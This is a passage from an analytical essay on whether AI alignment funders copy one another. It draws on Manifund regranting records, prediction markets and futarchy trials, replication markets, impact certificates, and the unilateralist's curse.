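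Kidd wrote that he had seen Hoogland at MATS, found his research impressive, and thought he responded well to criticism. Kidd had also met Daniel Murfet, the mathematician who first proposed developmental interpretability, and liked how he presented his research. But after reading several posts and watching several talks, Kidd felt that he still didn't "entirely grasp the research direction". He said he could have spent more time on it but was already confident enough to recommend $20,000. The team had also told him that it needed the money within a week to hire another research assistant.

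Kidd used his own knowledge of the people and relied heavily on others to assess the research itself. This is roughly what the theory predicts when investigating takes effort and someone better informed has already given money.

In his write-up, Kidd named three people who endorsed Hoogland: Hubinger, Murfet and David Krueger. These amount to fewer than three independent opinions, because the original Manifund proposal lists Murfet as a team member and Hubinger's endorsement overlaps with his own grant. But a later funder would learn from the write-up how Hoogland had behaved at MATS, which the list of gifts doesn't show.

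It is less clear whether the public comments helped the team get money from SFF. Hoogland told Richardson he was "pretty sure" that public backing had played a significant role. Richardson thinks the team would probably have got the later money anyway. The team had already applied to SFF when it posted its proposal on Manifund. Manifund has also been inconsistent about whose comments mattered, crediting Hubinger and Kidd in 2025 and Hubinger, Abramovitch and Weinberg in 2026. None of these accounts quotes anyone from SFF.

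The $160 million is even harder to trace back to Hubinger. Coefficient Giving had already funded Timaeus, and by 2026 it could look at almost three years of published research. Only about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, and most of the others came from the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* mentions neither Timaeus nor Manifund. It does say that the funder confirmed the grant only six weeks after the first conversation, and that $52 million of it depends on hiring and computing needs.

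The team's next request on Manifund was much less successful. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that the team asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. If regrantors had simply followed earlier support, a team with so many public endorsements should have raised more. Regrantors may have expected larger funders to pay, which would be crowding out, or found the request too big for their budgets. SFF, Coefficient Giving and the UK institute did help cover the team's remaining costs.

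### A regrantor who usually went first

Joel Becker was a regrantor with a small budget in 2023. (He dates his time as a regrantor to 2022, but the programme hadn't started then.) He gave a total of $51,000 to eight projects and was the first donor to nearly all of them. Most later received significant money from other people. On four of the projects, other regrantors commented that they agreed with his reasoning or deferred to it.

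Becker had doubted his own judgement, and he took these reactions as evidence that his peers valued it. The reactions are good evidence of that, but weaker evidence that he chose well. If other regrantors gave because Becker had, they might also have followed him in a bad choice.

One funder sometimes made a small grant to show interest in a project without endorsing it. He hoped this would speed up funding, inform others and improve "funder-chicken dynamics". This works only if people who see the grant know that it isn't an endorsement.

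Giving in public seems to have made Becker think more carefully, although concern for reputation can also lead funders to copy one another. He wrote that he didn't want to look foolish in front of his professional peers, and that he had to choose between projects that nobody had yet approved. He also left some projects he liked to funders who could evaluate them more easily, and those projects did get funded. This is all his own account, however, and he greatly enjoyed the job.

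Some of Becker's influence doesn't appear on the list of donors. He recommended a biosecurity project to another regrantor, Gavriel Kleinwaks, who gave it $41,700. Becker gave nothing because he had a conflict of interest. One of his own grants was recommended to him by someone who had previously funded its recipient. Anyone who studied only the public gifts would miss Becker's role in the first grant and wrongly treat him as an independent first funder in the second.

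### Grants that others didn't join

Most regrants on Manifund each come from a single regrantor, according to a comment by its co-founder Austin Chen in Richardson's review. The other regrantors did not necessarily disagree with those grants. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 for the computing costs of alignment projects that Ethan Perez was mentoring, and another $200,000 two months later after seeing their progress. He wrote that he put a lot of weight on Perez's enthusiasm for the projects, so he was also relying on someone else's judgement, though not another funder's.

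Kidd's other grants show how little can be inferred from an amount alone. He paid the whole cost of an AI safety course in Australia because he thought he knew the local talent better than other funders. He gave PIBBSS, a programme for exploratory alignment research, only its $25,000 minimum so that others would have time to consider it. He wrote that he didn't know how to evaluate such research and preferred to defer to experts, and he thought PIBBSS itself could provide the expertise. He chose $2,000 for a forecasting project "somewhat arbitrarily".

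Kidd also held back from projects he admired. He thought the Center for AI Safety was great and expected to give to it, but first wanted to look for projects that the large funders were less likely to cover. A visitor who saw only the gifts would not know this, and might take the lack of a gift from him as a bad sign about the project.

Epoch AI, a research group, received $200,000 from Aschenbrenner for a new test of AI models. Epoch had other funders, but none for this project. Richardson therefore wondered whether Epoch's leaders and earlier funders thought less of the project than of the group's other work. They may have, but the proposal was mostly confidential, so few people could have judged it.

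The large funders were the first to fund Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of about $1.5 million in June 2023. Between August and December, Hubinger, Abramovitch and Tristan Hume added $335,000 through Manifund. By then Apollo had about $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF.

The regrantors may have decided to fund Apollo without copying these institutions. Hume, who worked at the AI company Anthropic, had met two of Apollo's founders and wrote that their research had contributed to his company's work. Manifund reported that many regrantors had become excited about Apollo independently, and that three of them then coordinated the funding. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over both Apollo and Timaeus, in which everyone thought the organisation was good but nobody knew who should pay. Several gifts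 in quick succession can therefore occur because funders who already agreed have settled who will pay.

### Manifund's list of successes

To raise money for 2026, Manifund published a list of six successes: Timaeus, Apollo, Robert Long's research on AI consciousness, interpretability tools by Neuronpedia and Joseph Bloom, the WMDP test of AI models' hazardous knowledge, and the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk.

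Manifund chose these grants because it knew how they had turned out. It also asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to rank Manifund's best grants in retrospect, and Manifund's six successes match Claude's first five choices and its eighth. The match is a weak check, because anyone looking back will tend to pick organisations that have since become well known.

The list covers seven of the 201 projects in Manifund's records. Manifund argues that a few great successes can justify a whole programme, which is reasonable for speculative research. But a funder who chose at random from the same applicants would also have had some successes. It would be fairer to compare all the projects that regrantors funded in 2023 with those they turned down, and to have the results assessed by judges who didn't know which had been funded. About 150 projects applied through the website that year, so there would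 be plenty to compare.

Three of the six successes had more than one regrantor behind them, although most grants have only one. Regrantors may choose better when several agree, but projects with several backers also get more attention, which makes them more likely to end up on such a list.

Several of the projects are judged successful partly because they later raised more money. Long went on to found an organisation that has raised over $2 million, and ChinaTalk has won grants from three other funders. If later funders follow earlier ones, these grants are partly a measure of copying. Use of the work is better evidence. For example, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia's tools, and WMDP has become a standard test in research on making models forget dangerous information.

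The problem is most serious in Manifund's estimate of the Timaeus grant's value. Manifund assumes that Timaeus deserves credit for 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, so Manifund calculates a 53-fold return. The regrantors' share would be worth about $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on regranting in total.

Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If Timaeus deserves credit for less than about 14% of the grant, its value falls below $5.2 million. It also falls slightly below that figure if the credit stays at 20% but the calculation excludes the $52 million that Resolution may never receive. Even a correct calculation would not show whether the research was good or whether Timaeus would have succeeded without the regrantors.

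### Arguments for and against openness

Manifund argues that openness lets funders see what others are funding and fill the gaps. It also brings applicants attention. Gavin Leech's survey of AI safety research, for example, began with $9,000 from two regrantors. An Open Philanthropy employee then learned of it from Manifund's post on an online forum, and the foundation added $5,000. The post may have mattered mainly because it made the employee aware of the project, regardless of what he thought of the regrantors' judgement.

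Openness also lets outsiders raise objections. Chen has said that Manifund paused two of about 160 grants after others raised concerns. This shows that scrutiny sometimes has an effect, but not how many problems it missed.

He gave these figures in reply to a donor who asked who does the checking and worried about wrongly assuming that Manifund had done it. Chen explained that Manifund reads the proposal and briefly looks up the applicant online. It checks whether a grant is legitimate and leaves donors to judge whether it is worthwhile. For grants of about $10,000 or more, it usually takes extra reassurance from the support of donors or regrantors. The risk is that donors rely on Manifund while Manifund relies on donors, much as a gatekeeper and earlier funders may rely on each other under a threshold.

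Critics have mostly worried about privacy. When the programme started, a commenter pointed out that some requests concerned personal matters such as medical expenses. Another noted that public applications are riskier for people with unusual names, because anyone who searches for the name will find them. Researchers with sensitive ideas may also not want to announce them. Manifund accepted that some grants shouldn't be public and advised those applicants to go elsewhere. Its records therefore omit some of the projects that funders may have known least about.

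Public names can also expose conflicts of interest. One commenter objected that Chen's partner, Weinberg, had a $50,000 budget despite her lack of experience. Chen replied that they had recently married, that he had consulted the charity's advisers before hiring her, and that they both had budgets mainly to test the site as users. The commenter then found the arrangement more acceptable, though still a little strange.

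The Future Fund's secrecy had problems of its own. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried that the field might be returning to the "freewheeling regranting" of 2022 and asked what had gone wrong then. Chen answered that the Future Fund had hidden its regrantors' identities to avoid distorting the community, and that this might not have worked. Young had heard of groups of friends who performed for regrantors, and of a regrantor who gave money to people they found attractive. If these second-hand reports are true, some applicants knew who the regrantors were anyway, and secrecy mainly kept outsiders from noticing favouritism.

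Chen and Young also disagree about which mistakes matter most. Young wants stricter reporting of conflicts of interest and money for journalists to investigate large funders. Chen thinks the major errors were failures to act. If Chen is right, copying does the most harm when it leads funders to pass over good projects, and the public record is least useful for detecting those omissions.

### A few large funders and a lot of new money

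Manifund's grants make up a tiny part of alignment funding. The table gives estimates from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest compiled in mid-2026, for some of the main funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
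| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving provided nearly three-quarters of the money the digest lists for 2025 and is expected to provide about 56% in 2026, or about 90% together with Longview and the OpenAI Foundation. These shares are rough, because some amounts are guesses and the digest's totals include some money twice. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 and Coefficient Giving made 226 public, but Manifund's were far smaller.

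When one funder is this large, others have to guess what it will do. A commenter on Manifund's timeline recalled that people who allocate SFF's money had said they were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. If Coefficient Giving then turns the project down, smaller funders may take the rejection as a judgment of the project's quality.

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that there are only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Several organisations that fund the same project may therefore have heard about it from the same few people.

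Coefficient Giving now makes larger grants and has shortened its investigations. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Faster decisions help projects start sooner, but a funder with less time to investigate has more reason to rely on what others think.

AI wealth may soon create many new donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects this wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The figure covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock-market listings. Much of the money would belong to the companies' staff, some of whom understand AI well but have never evaluated a grant proposal.

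These donors will have to decide whose advice to trust, and public endorsements may not be candid. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Chen he thinks people recommend Longview too warmly to Anthropic employees because they fear the money would otherwise not go to charity. He also expects advisers to avoid telling donors about some grants because another funder would be angry. Habryka has an interest in the matter because he is building a competing system, Lightcone Commons. But if he is right, a new donor could see many people endorse the same adviser and learn little about what they privately believe.

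Others are building tools to help new donors compare projects. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of funding opportunities with a "trust and signal layer", along with $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Such a layer could spread expert knowledge more widely, but it could also lead hundreds of donors to rely on the same few early opinions.

### What grant records could reveal

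Manifund's database Trace has made the history of alignment funding easier to study. At launch, it covered $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003, according to *Announcing Trace*. Users can search by organisation or funder and download all the grants. Where funders haven't published an amount, Trace may give a rough figure, labelled as an estimate.

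Researchers could use Trace to check how often a small grant comes before a large one, and how long the gap usually is. But they could not infer copying from that pattern alone, for the same reasons as on crowdfunding platforms. Trace's makers hope to add other people's comments and endorsements, which could help show what funders already knew.

No causal study of copying among alignment funders appears to have been published. Manifund's year-end deadlines might make one possible, much as refunds did on Seedrs. Some projects got money in December 2023 partly because regrantors had to use up their budgets. Manifund turned down two others that it would normally have approved, because it had promised more money than it had. Researchers could follow what happened to both groups, since the shortage had nothing to do with the quality of the two rejected projects. Two projects are far too few to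 draw conclusions from, but a larger programme that ran out of money in the same way could provide a useful test.

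## Prediction markets as a way to collect funders' judgements

In a prediction market, people bet on a question such as whether a research project will meet its aims. A share typically pays $1 if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 62 cents implies a chance of roughly 62%. The price is public and depends on earlier trades, but in theory traders have much less reason than donors to copy each other, because each purchase makes the next one more expensive.

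### Why a changing price discourages copying

In the basic cascade model, a third funder who sees two earlier gifts also gives, even if their own information about the project is unfavourable. They do so because the project still seems worth funding and a donation costs the same however many others have already given.

Suppose signals are again right 60% of the time, but the first two funders bought shares instead, and the price rose to 69 cents to reflect their two good signals. If the third funder has a good signal, they think a share is worth 77 cents and buy. If they have a bad signal, they think a share is worth only 60 cents and bet against the project. Either way the trade reveals their signal, so evidence keeps accumulating. Someone who hasn't investigated would pay 69 cents for a share worth 69 cents, so they would gain nothing by following the crowd.

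*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) shows that price changes prevent herding when traders are unsure about only one thing, such as how much a piece of news affects an asset's value. Once the price reflects the public history, a trader can profit only from a private signal.

### How a formula sets the price

An ordinary market needs a buyer and a seller at the same moment, and a market on a small research project may not attract both. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposed market scoring rules to solve this. A market scoring rule is a formula that sets a price at all times and changes it with every trade. It works like an automatic dealer when many people trade, and pays a person for accuracy when they are the only trader.

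The logarithmic version uses the function

C = b·ln(Σ exp(q_i/b)),

where q_i is the number of shares that traders hold in outcome i, and b is a number chosen by the organiser. A trader pays the amount by which their purchase raises C.

Suppose b is 100, the outcomes are success and failure, and nobody has traded yet. C is 100·ln 2, or about 69.3, and each share costs 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 success shares raises C to about 97.4 and pays the difference, about $28.10. The price moves to about 62 cents. If the project succeeds, the trader collects $50, a profit of about $21.90. A second trader who copies the purchase pays about $33.90 for the same 50 shares.

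The organiser pays for this, but can lose at most $69.3 in this example, however many people trade. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, notes that getting an estimate from a group this way costs no more than getting one from an individual.

The rewards are small, though. With b at 100, someone who moves the price from 50% to 60% because of a good signal can expect to earn about $2. That might pay for a few minutes' reading but not for a week's investigation. To raise the reward to $200, the organiser would have to set b at 10,000 and risk losing up to about $6,900 on every project. A cheap market therefore encourages people to use evidence they already have but gives them little reason to look for more.

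### When traders still follow one another

Traders may follow the trend if they are also unsure whether there has been any news. Avery and Zemsky find that this need not distort prices, because the market discounts trades made during a herd. But they also find that herding can push the price well away from the true value in the short run when traders don't know how well informed the others are. Romano, in *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics*, adds that cascades may develop when people differ in how much they dislike risk.

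Funders are often unsure how much other funders know. Suppose five people buy shares in a project. If each had investigated and found a favourable signal that is right 60% of the time, the chance of success would be 88%. If only the first had investigated and the others had copied, it would be 60%. An automatic pricing formula would give the same price in both cases, because it moves the price by the same amount whoever is buying. If the others had copied, the price would be corrected only if someone realised that the buyers knew little and bet against them.

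A founder could also buy shares to make a project look good. With b at 100, pushing the price from 50% to 80% costs about $92, which is very little if a $20,000 grant depends on the price. Manipulation does create a reward for correcting it, because a trader who notices it and knows that the true chance is 50% can expect to earn about $22 by pushing the price back.

Forecasting contests that score people on accuracy alone reward copying more than a market scoring rule does, under which a forecaster who leaves the price unchanged earns nothing. *The copier line* examines 423,396 forecasts from a benchmark for AI forecasters, which includes questions taken from prediction markets. One AI model's forecasts tracked the prices it had seen almost exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests.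 A forecaster in such a contest can therefore get a respectable score by repeating the price.

### Bets on whether studies replicate

The best evidence on markets in science comes from bets on whether published findings will replicate, meaning that other researchers get a similar result when they repeat the study. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, gave psychology researchers $100 each to trade on 44 replications. Before trading, the participants answered a survey on how likely each study was to replicate. Comparing their answers with the final prices shows what trading adds to independent judgements.

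The final market price correctly predicted the result of 71% of the 41 replications finished in time, counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success. The average survey answer was right for 58%. Giving more weight to people who considered themselves experts lowered the survey's accuracy to 50%.

Later rounds mostly found a smaller advantage for markets. The table's first four rows come from *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) and include the psychology studies just described, except one that had no survey answers. The last row comes from *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026). The third column shows how often someone would have been right by always guessing the more common outcome, though nobody knew in advance which outcome that would be.

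| Field | Findings | Always guessing the more common outcome | Survey | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 40 | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Classic studies of judgement and social behaviour | 28 | 57% | 64% | 64% |

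Across the first four projects, markets were right 73% of the time and surveys 66%, a difference that could be due to chance. Prices did significantly better when confidence was also taken into account, missing the outcome by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for the average survey answer. But Gordon and colleagues also used the share of participants who thought each finding would replicate as a forecast, and it missed by 0.39, almost as little as the market.

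Predicting replication from the p-value alone would have been about as accurate as using the markets. Findings with strong statistical evidence, meaning a p-value of 0.005 or less, replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest 28% of the time. This implies that predicting replication only for the findings with strong evidence would have been right about 73% of the time. Traders could look up the p-values too, so the prices may largely reflect public information. Proposals for speculative research rarely include a number that is as useful for prediction.

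About 65% of the total reduction in price error happened in the first hour, and trades near the end of the market did not consistently help. Participants had already given their estimates in the survey, so the first trades probably put those estimates into the price. If so, watching one another trade did little to make prices more accurate.

Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt whether the small gain in accuracy justifies the extra cost of a market. They also point out that the survey always came first. People may have answered it more carefully because they were about to bet money, in which case a survey on its own would do worse.

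Structured group discussion is another alternative. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares it with markets, using forecasts for 3,000 papers. On the 37 papers used to check the forecasts, markets were right 73% of the time and discussion groups 68%. The uncertainty ranges around these figures overlap so much that either method could be better.

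All these markets had plenty of willing traders. Gordon and colleagues found an average of 76 trades per finding, and it took 69 trades to get 90% of the improvement in accuracy. Manifund received about 150 applications through its website in 2023, so reaching 69 trades on each would take over 10,000 trades. If only the 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in Hazell's estimate took part, each would have to make between 170 and 345 trades. Opening the market to everyone would bring more trades, but many of the traders would know little about the research.

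### Letting forecasts choose the grants

Futarchy is a proposal to use market forecasts to make decisions. The organiser opens a market for each option, asks traders what would happen if it chose that option, and then chooses the option with the best forecast.

Optimism, which supports a group of blockchain networks called the Superchain, tried this with grants in 2025. Traders and Optimism's usual grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 OP, Optimism's digital currency. The aim was to increase the value of assets deposited on the networks. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

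The two methods agreed on two projects. After 84 days, deposits in the traders' five projects had grown about $32.5 million more than those in the council's five. But one project, Balancer & Beets, accounted for most of the gap, and the council had ranked it sixth, one point short of its top five. The traders also picked the worst performer of all the projects chosen by either method. Because the methods differed on only three choices each, the result is very weak evidence of which is better.

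A commenter on the findings argued that the council was a poor comparison for the market because it had received little more than a list of names. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. The commenter suggested comparing the market with a random selection, which would at least show whether the traders knew anything useful.

The forecasts for the five winners add up to an increase of about $239 million, while the commenter put the actual increase at about $31 million. Only the ranking decided who got the money, so inflated forecasts would do no harm if traders inflated them all equally. But project teams had a reason to inflate their own. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* lists a first prize of 3,000 OP for accurate forecasting, while a team could win 100,000 OP by pushing its project into the top five. One participant complained in *Experimenting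 with Futarchy for Optimism Grant Allocation Decisions* that teams could easily coordinate in favour of their own projects. Play money made this worse, because traders lost no real money on bad forecasts.

Even an accurate forecast of growth may lead a funder to choose the wrong project. Suppose one project will grow by $40 million with or without a grant, and another will grow by $10 million with a grant and not at all without one. A market that forecasts only how much each will grow with a grant will rank the first project higher, although only the second needs the grant. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* treats whether the grants caused the growth as a separate question. To answer it in advance, the organiser would also need forecasts of how much each project would grow without a grant.

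AI safety researchers have tried futarchy too. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (September 2025), Geodesic, a new AI safety start-up, invited people to bet on proposals for MARS, a programme in Cambridge, England, that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors. Traders had about two weeks to estimate how likely each project was to do well if Geodesic selected it. As far as the organisers knew, this was the first public use of futarchy to choose specific research projects.

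### Bets on projects that nobody funds

If a project gets no money, nobody can find out how it would have done with a grant, so the organiser usually cancels the bets on it and returns the stakes. This gives traders a reason to ignore unpopular projects.

Suppose a fund will support the top five of 50 proposals. A trader discovers that the proposal in 40th place has a 60% chance of success, although its price is only 30%. If they buy shares and the proposal still misses the top five, they get their money back but earn nothing. They would do better to trade on the favourites. The proposal's price therefore stays low and it gets no grant, much as in a rejection cascade, and because it is never funded, nobody finds out that the price was wrong.

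The price can also overstate what a grant would achieve. Suppose half of all proposals are good, and a funder supports only those that pass a private check, which is right 80% of the time. Then 80% of funded projects will be good. A trader who knows nothing about a proposal should still price it at 80% "if funded", because funding would mean that it had passed the check. If the funder saw that price and skipped the check, only half of its grants would go to good projects.

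In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues let 162 social scientists trade on 41 published experiments. They promised to replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two of the remaining 17, chosen at random. A bet on one of those 17 had only a 2 in 17 chance of counting, so they multiplied its payoff by 8.5. The random selection and the larger payoff gave traders a reason to bet on every study.

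Ten of the 12 experiments with the highest prices replicated, compared with four of the 12 with the lowest. The prices clearly contained some information, but the survey before trading predicted the outcomes almost as well. Its average answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcomes, while the prices had a correlation of 0.51.

Choosing at random is more wasteful in grantmaking than in replication. People still learn something from replicating a middling study, whereas a random grant may support a project that hardly anyone believes in. The payoffs to bettors also vary more. If a fund chose one of 45 low-ranked proposals by lot, a bet on any of them would usually be cancelled but would occasionally pay 45 times the normal amount.

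Geodesic decided not to choose any projects at random, arguing that the options were similar and that the mentors could trade in the markets themselves. If the price already reflects what the mentors know, their choice adds no new information, which deals with the problem of the private check. But traders still have little reason to correct the price of a project that looks certain to lose.

### Waiting for results and deciding what counts

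Replication markets work partly because bets settle quickly and under clear rules. Dreber and colleagues chose studies that teams expected to repeat within two months, and a statistical test settled each bet. Research grants can take years to show results. If a market on the success of Hoogland's project had opened when Hubinger backed it in August 2023, it might not have settled until 2026.

Long waits make prices less informative. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a certain payment of $1 in three years is worth only about 86 cents today. Nobody would push the price of a sure success above that unless the market paid interest. By the same reasoning, a certain failure could trade at 14 cents. Traders who plan to sell long before the result is known also have to guess what other people will pay, which gives them another reason to follow the crowd.

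Vague criteria cause trouble even over short periods. Both the traders and the council in Optimism's trial ranked a project called Rocket Pool among their top two, and the traders expected it to add $59 million in deposits. It added nothing under the official measure. People seem to have confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with deposits of the tokens it issues, and the measure counted only deposits in Rocket Pool itself.

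*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* aims for more precision in a forecasting exercise on AI safety donations. It compares 18 public funding proposals by asking whether particular people or institutions would act on the work. For the campaign group ControlAI, the question was whether a sitting parliamentarian would sign a public statement. For Transluce, it was whether a leading AI company or government institute would document its use of Transluce's tools in an official evaluation of a model.

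These tests are clear, but the organisers had to leave out proposals that didn't fit them, such as community spaces and projects to raise public awareness. A test based on adoption would also disadvantage exploratory research such as Hoogland's, because a well-founded negative answer would count as a failure.

A panel of judges can settle bets sooner, and on broader questions. *Deep Funding* describes a market on the relative value of open-source software projects. A jury periodically checks some of the prices, and the organisers planned to distribute $350,000 according to the resulting values. But traders have to predict the jury's opinion, so if the jurors share a mistaken view that is fashionable in their field, traders will profit most by betting in line with it. The jury also looks mainly at prices that have moved a lot or that someone pays to have checked, so an error that everyone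 agrees on could easily go uncorrected.

In other markets, traders bet on which projects will receive money. In a trial by Filecoin, a data storage network, they bet on which projects would finish in the top and bottom tenths of a funding round. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports much more trading on the likely winners than on the likely losers. Such bets settle quickly, but a correct price shows only that traders predicted the funders' decisions. If funders looked at the prices before deciding, they could make the forecasts come true whether or not the projects were any good.

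### Investing in a project's future reward

Impact certificates are another way to pay people for spotting good projects early. As Manifund describes its version, a founder sells shares in any funding or prizes the project may win later. Suppose an investor pays $500 for a tenth of a certificate. If a donor later decides the work was worth $12,000 and buys the whole certificate, the investor receives $1,200. If nobody buys it, the investor loses the $500.

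The blog Astral Codex Ten and the prediction market company Manifold tested the idea with forecasting projects. They promised at least $20,000 for successful work, and investors funded 18 projects in return for a share of any payout. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* reports that five judges assessed the projects after six months. Some had collapsed and lost their investors all their money, while others were worth far more than investors had expected. Early projects are hard to judge even independently, so the investors' mistakes don't show that they copied one another.

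Certificates discourage copying only if shares in popular projects become more expensive. Manifund first let investors buy shares immediately. In a later version, investors made offers, and the sales went through only if the offers covered the founder's minimum costs by a deadline. With this kind of all-or-nothing threshold, a cautious investor may rely on others to stop a bad project. If a founder sells every share at the same price, later investors can copy earlier ones as easily as donors can.

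Certificates also make doubts hard to see. In an ordinary prediction market, someone who thinks a project will fail can bet against it and lower the price. Unless a platform lets people sell certificates they don't own, a sceptical investor can only decline to buy, and others can't tell that they considered the project. The price may then reflect mainly the most optimistic opinions. Investors also have little reason to worry about projects that might do serious harm, because they can lose no more than they paid.

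The final reward still depends on a later funder's judgement. If that funder is impressed by fame or by other grants, investors will look for projects likely to become famous. In the trial, a panel of five assessed 18 small projects after six months. A buyer of alignment research might have to assess work whose value is still disputed years later, and investors would have to trust that the buyer will still have money.

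## What to show funders of speculative alignment research, and when

Hiding earlier grants makes funders less likely to copy one another, but it also keeps them from learning what others have found about a project. How much a platform should show depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose five funders look at a good but unusual project, and each has a 30% chance of seeing its promise. If they judge independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one will fund it (1 − 0.7⁵). If four of them copy whatever the first one does, the chance is 30%.

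Harmful projects also find money more easily when funders decide independently. Some alignment research could do damage, for instance by making AI systems more capable without making them safer. If each of five funders has a 10% chance of mistakenly backing such a project, the chance that at least one backs it is 41% when all five judge independently and 10% when four copy the first.

A good project gets 1.5 grants on average whether or not funders copy each other, but with copying it gets all five or none. Independent decisions therefore help most when a single grant is enough to start the work.

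| How the funders decide | Good unusual project goes ahead | Harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Four copy the first | 30% | 10% |
| Independently, and one grant is enough | 83% | 41% |
| Independently, and the project needs two grants | 47% | 8% |
| Independently, and the project needs three grants | 16% | 1% |

Requiring two independent supporters gives better results than copying for both kinds of project. But an unusual project that needs three grants is more likely to get them from funders who copy, because few funders would choose it on their own.

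Each additional independent funder also helps less than the one before. When one grant is enough for a project to go ahead, the second funder raises a good project's chances by 21 percentage points and a harmful project's by nine. The fifth raises both by about seven. When many funders are already considering a project, adding another who can fund it alone may do as much harm as good.

### When only one funder says yes

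*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when any member of a group can act without the others' agreement. It compares this to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In the paper's model, everyone wants what is best for all, and each person makes an honest but imperfect estimate of an action's value. Suppose an action is harmful enough that each person has only a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

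Sharing evidence may settle the disagreement. If it doesn't, each person can ask what they would believe if they knew everybody else had decided against acting. In one version of the model, if only one person can act, they should do anything that looks better than doing nothing. If four people can act, each should do so only if the action looks at least one standard deviation better than average. The group can also vote or let one person decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would avoid much of the harm, because nobody else could act on a mistaken estimate. Copying the first funder has a similar effect, which is why it keeps the figure for harmful projects at 10%.

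A funder can apply the same reasoning to a proposal. Suppose good and harmful projects are equally common, and a funder has a 30% chance of liking a good one and a 10% chance of liking a harmful one, as before. A funder who likes a proposal should then think it has a 75% chance of being good. If the funder learns that four others investigated it independently and declined, that chance falls to 52%.

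But funders shouldn't simply follow the majority. The case for conformity is weakest for projects whose value only a few people can see. Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors in either direction are equally likely, so in their model most people recognise a good action and a majority vote works well. In the funding example, most funders miss the good project, and a majority of five would approve it only 16% of the time.

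Bostrom and colleagues also admit that history may not support their advice, since many important advances began with people who defied their contemporaries. That reading of history could be wrong if people remember the successes better than the failures. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes their admission and argues against their advice.

Both arguments can hold for different grants. If a theory of neural networks turns out to be worthless, the funder loses money and the researcher loses time, but if a project publishes a dangerous technique, everyone may suffer. So it makes sense to let a single enthusiast fund a project that will probably fail harmlessly, but to ask for a second, independent supporter when a project could do serious damage. If harmful and good projects are equally common, requiring the second supporter is better once a harmful project does at least 1.1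 times as much harm as a good one does good.

Letting any one funder veto a project would be a cruder protection. If each of five funders independently has a 10% chance of mistaking a safe project for a dangerous one, they will block 41% of safe projects.

### Mistakes that nobody discovers

In the basic cascade model, occasional outside news corrects most mistakes. Alignment research produces such news slowly. If a project takes three years to show results and funders meet every three months, they will hold 12 funding rounds before they learn whether the first decision was right. Even then, they may disagree about what the results mean.

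Funders may never discover that they wrongly rejected a project, because a project without money produces no results. *Designing Social Learning* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2024) models a similar problem with product reviews. Customers arrive one at a time, buy only if they expect the product to be worth its price, and then write reviews to help later customers. If people wrongly believe that the product is good, they keep buying it, and their bad experiences can correct the belief. But if they wrongly believe that it is bad, they stop buying it, so there are no new reviews to correct them.

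Smirnov and Starkov find that reviewers help later customers most by describing very good and very bad experiences accurately and being vague about some of those in between. They apply this to science and argue that researchers should sometimes withhold mildly negative results.

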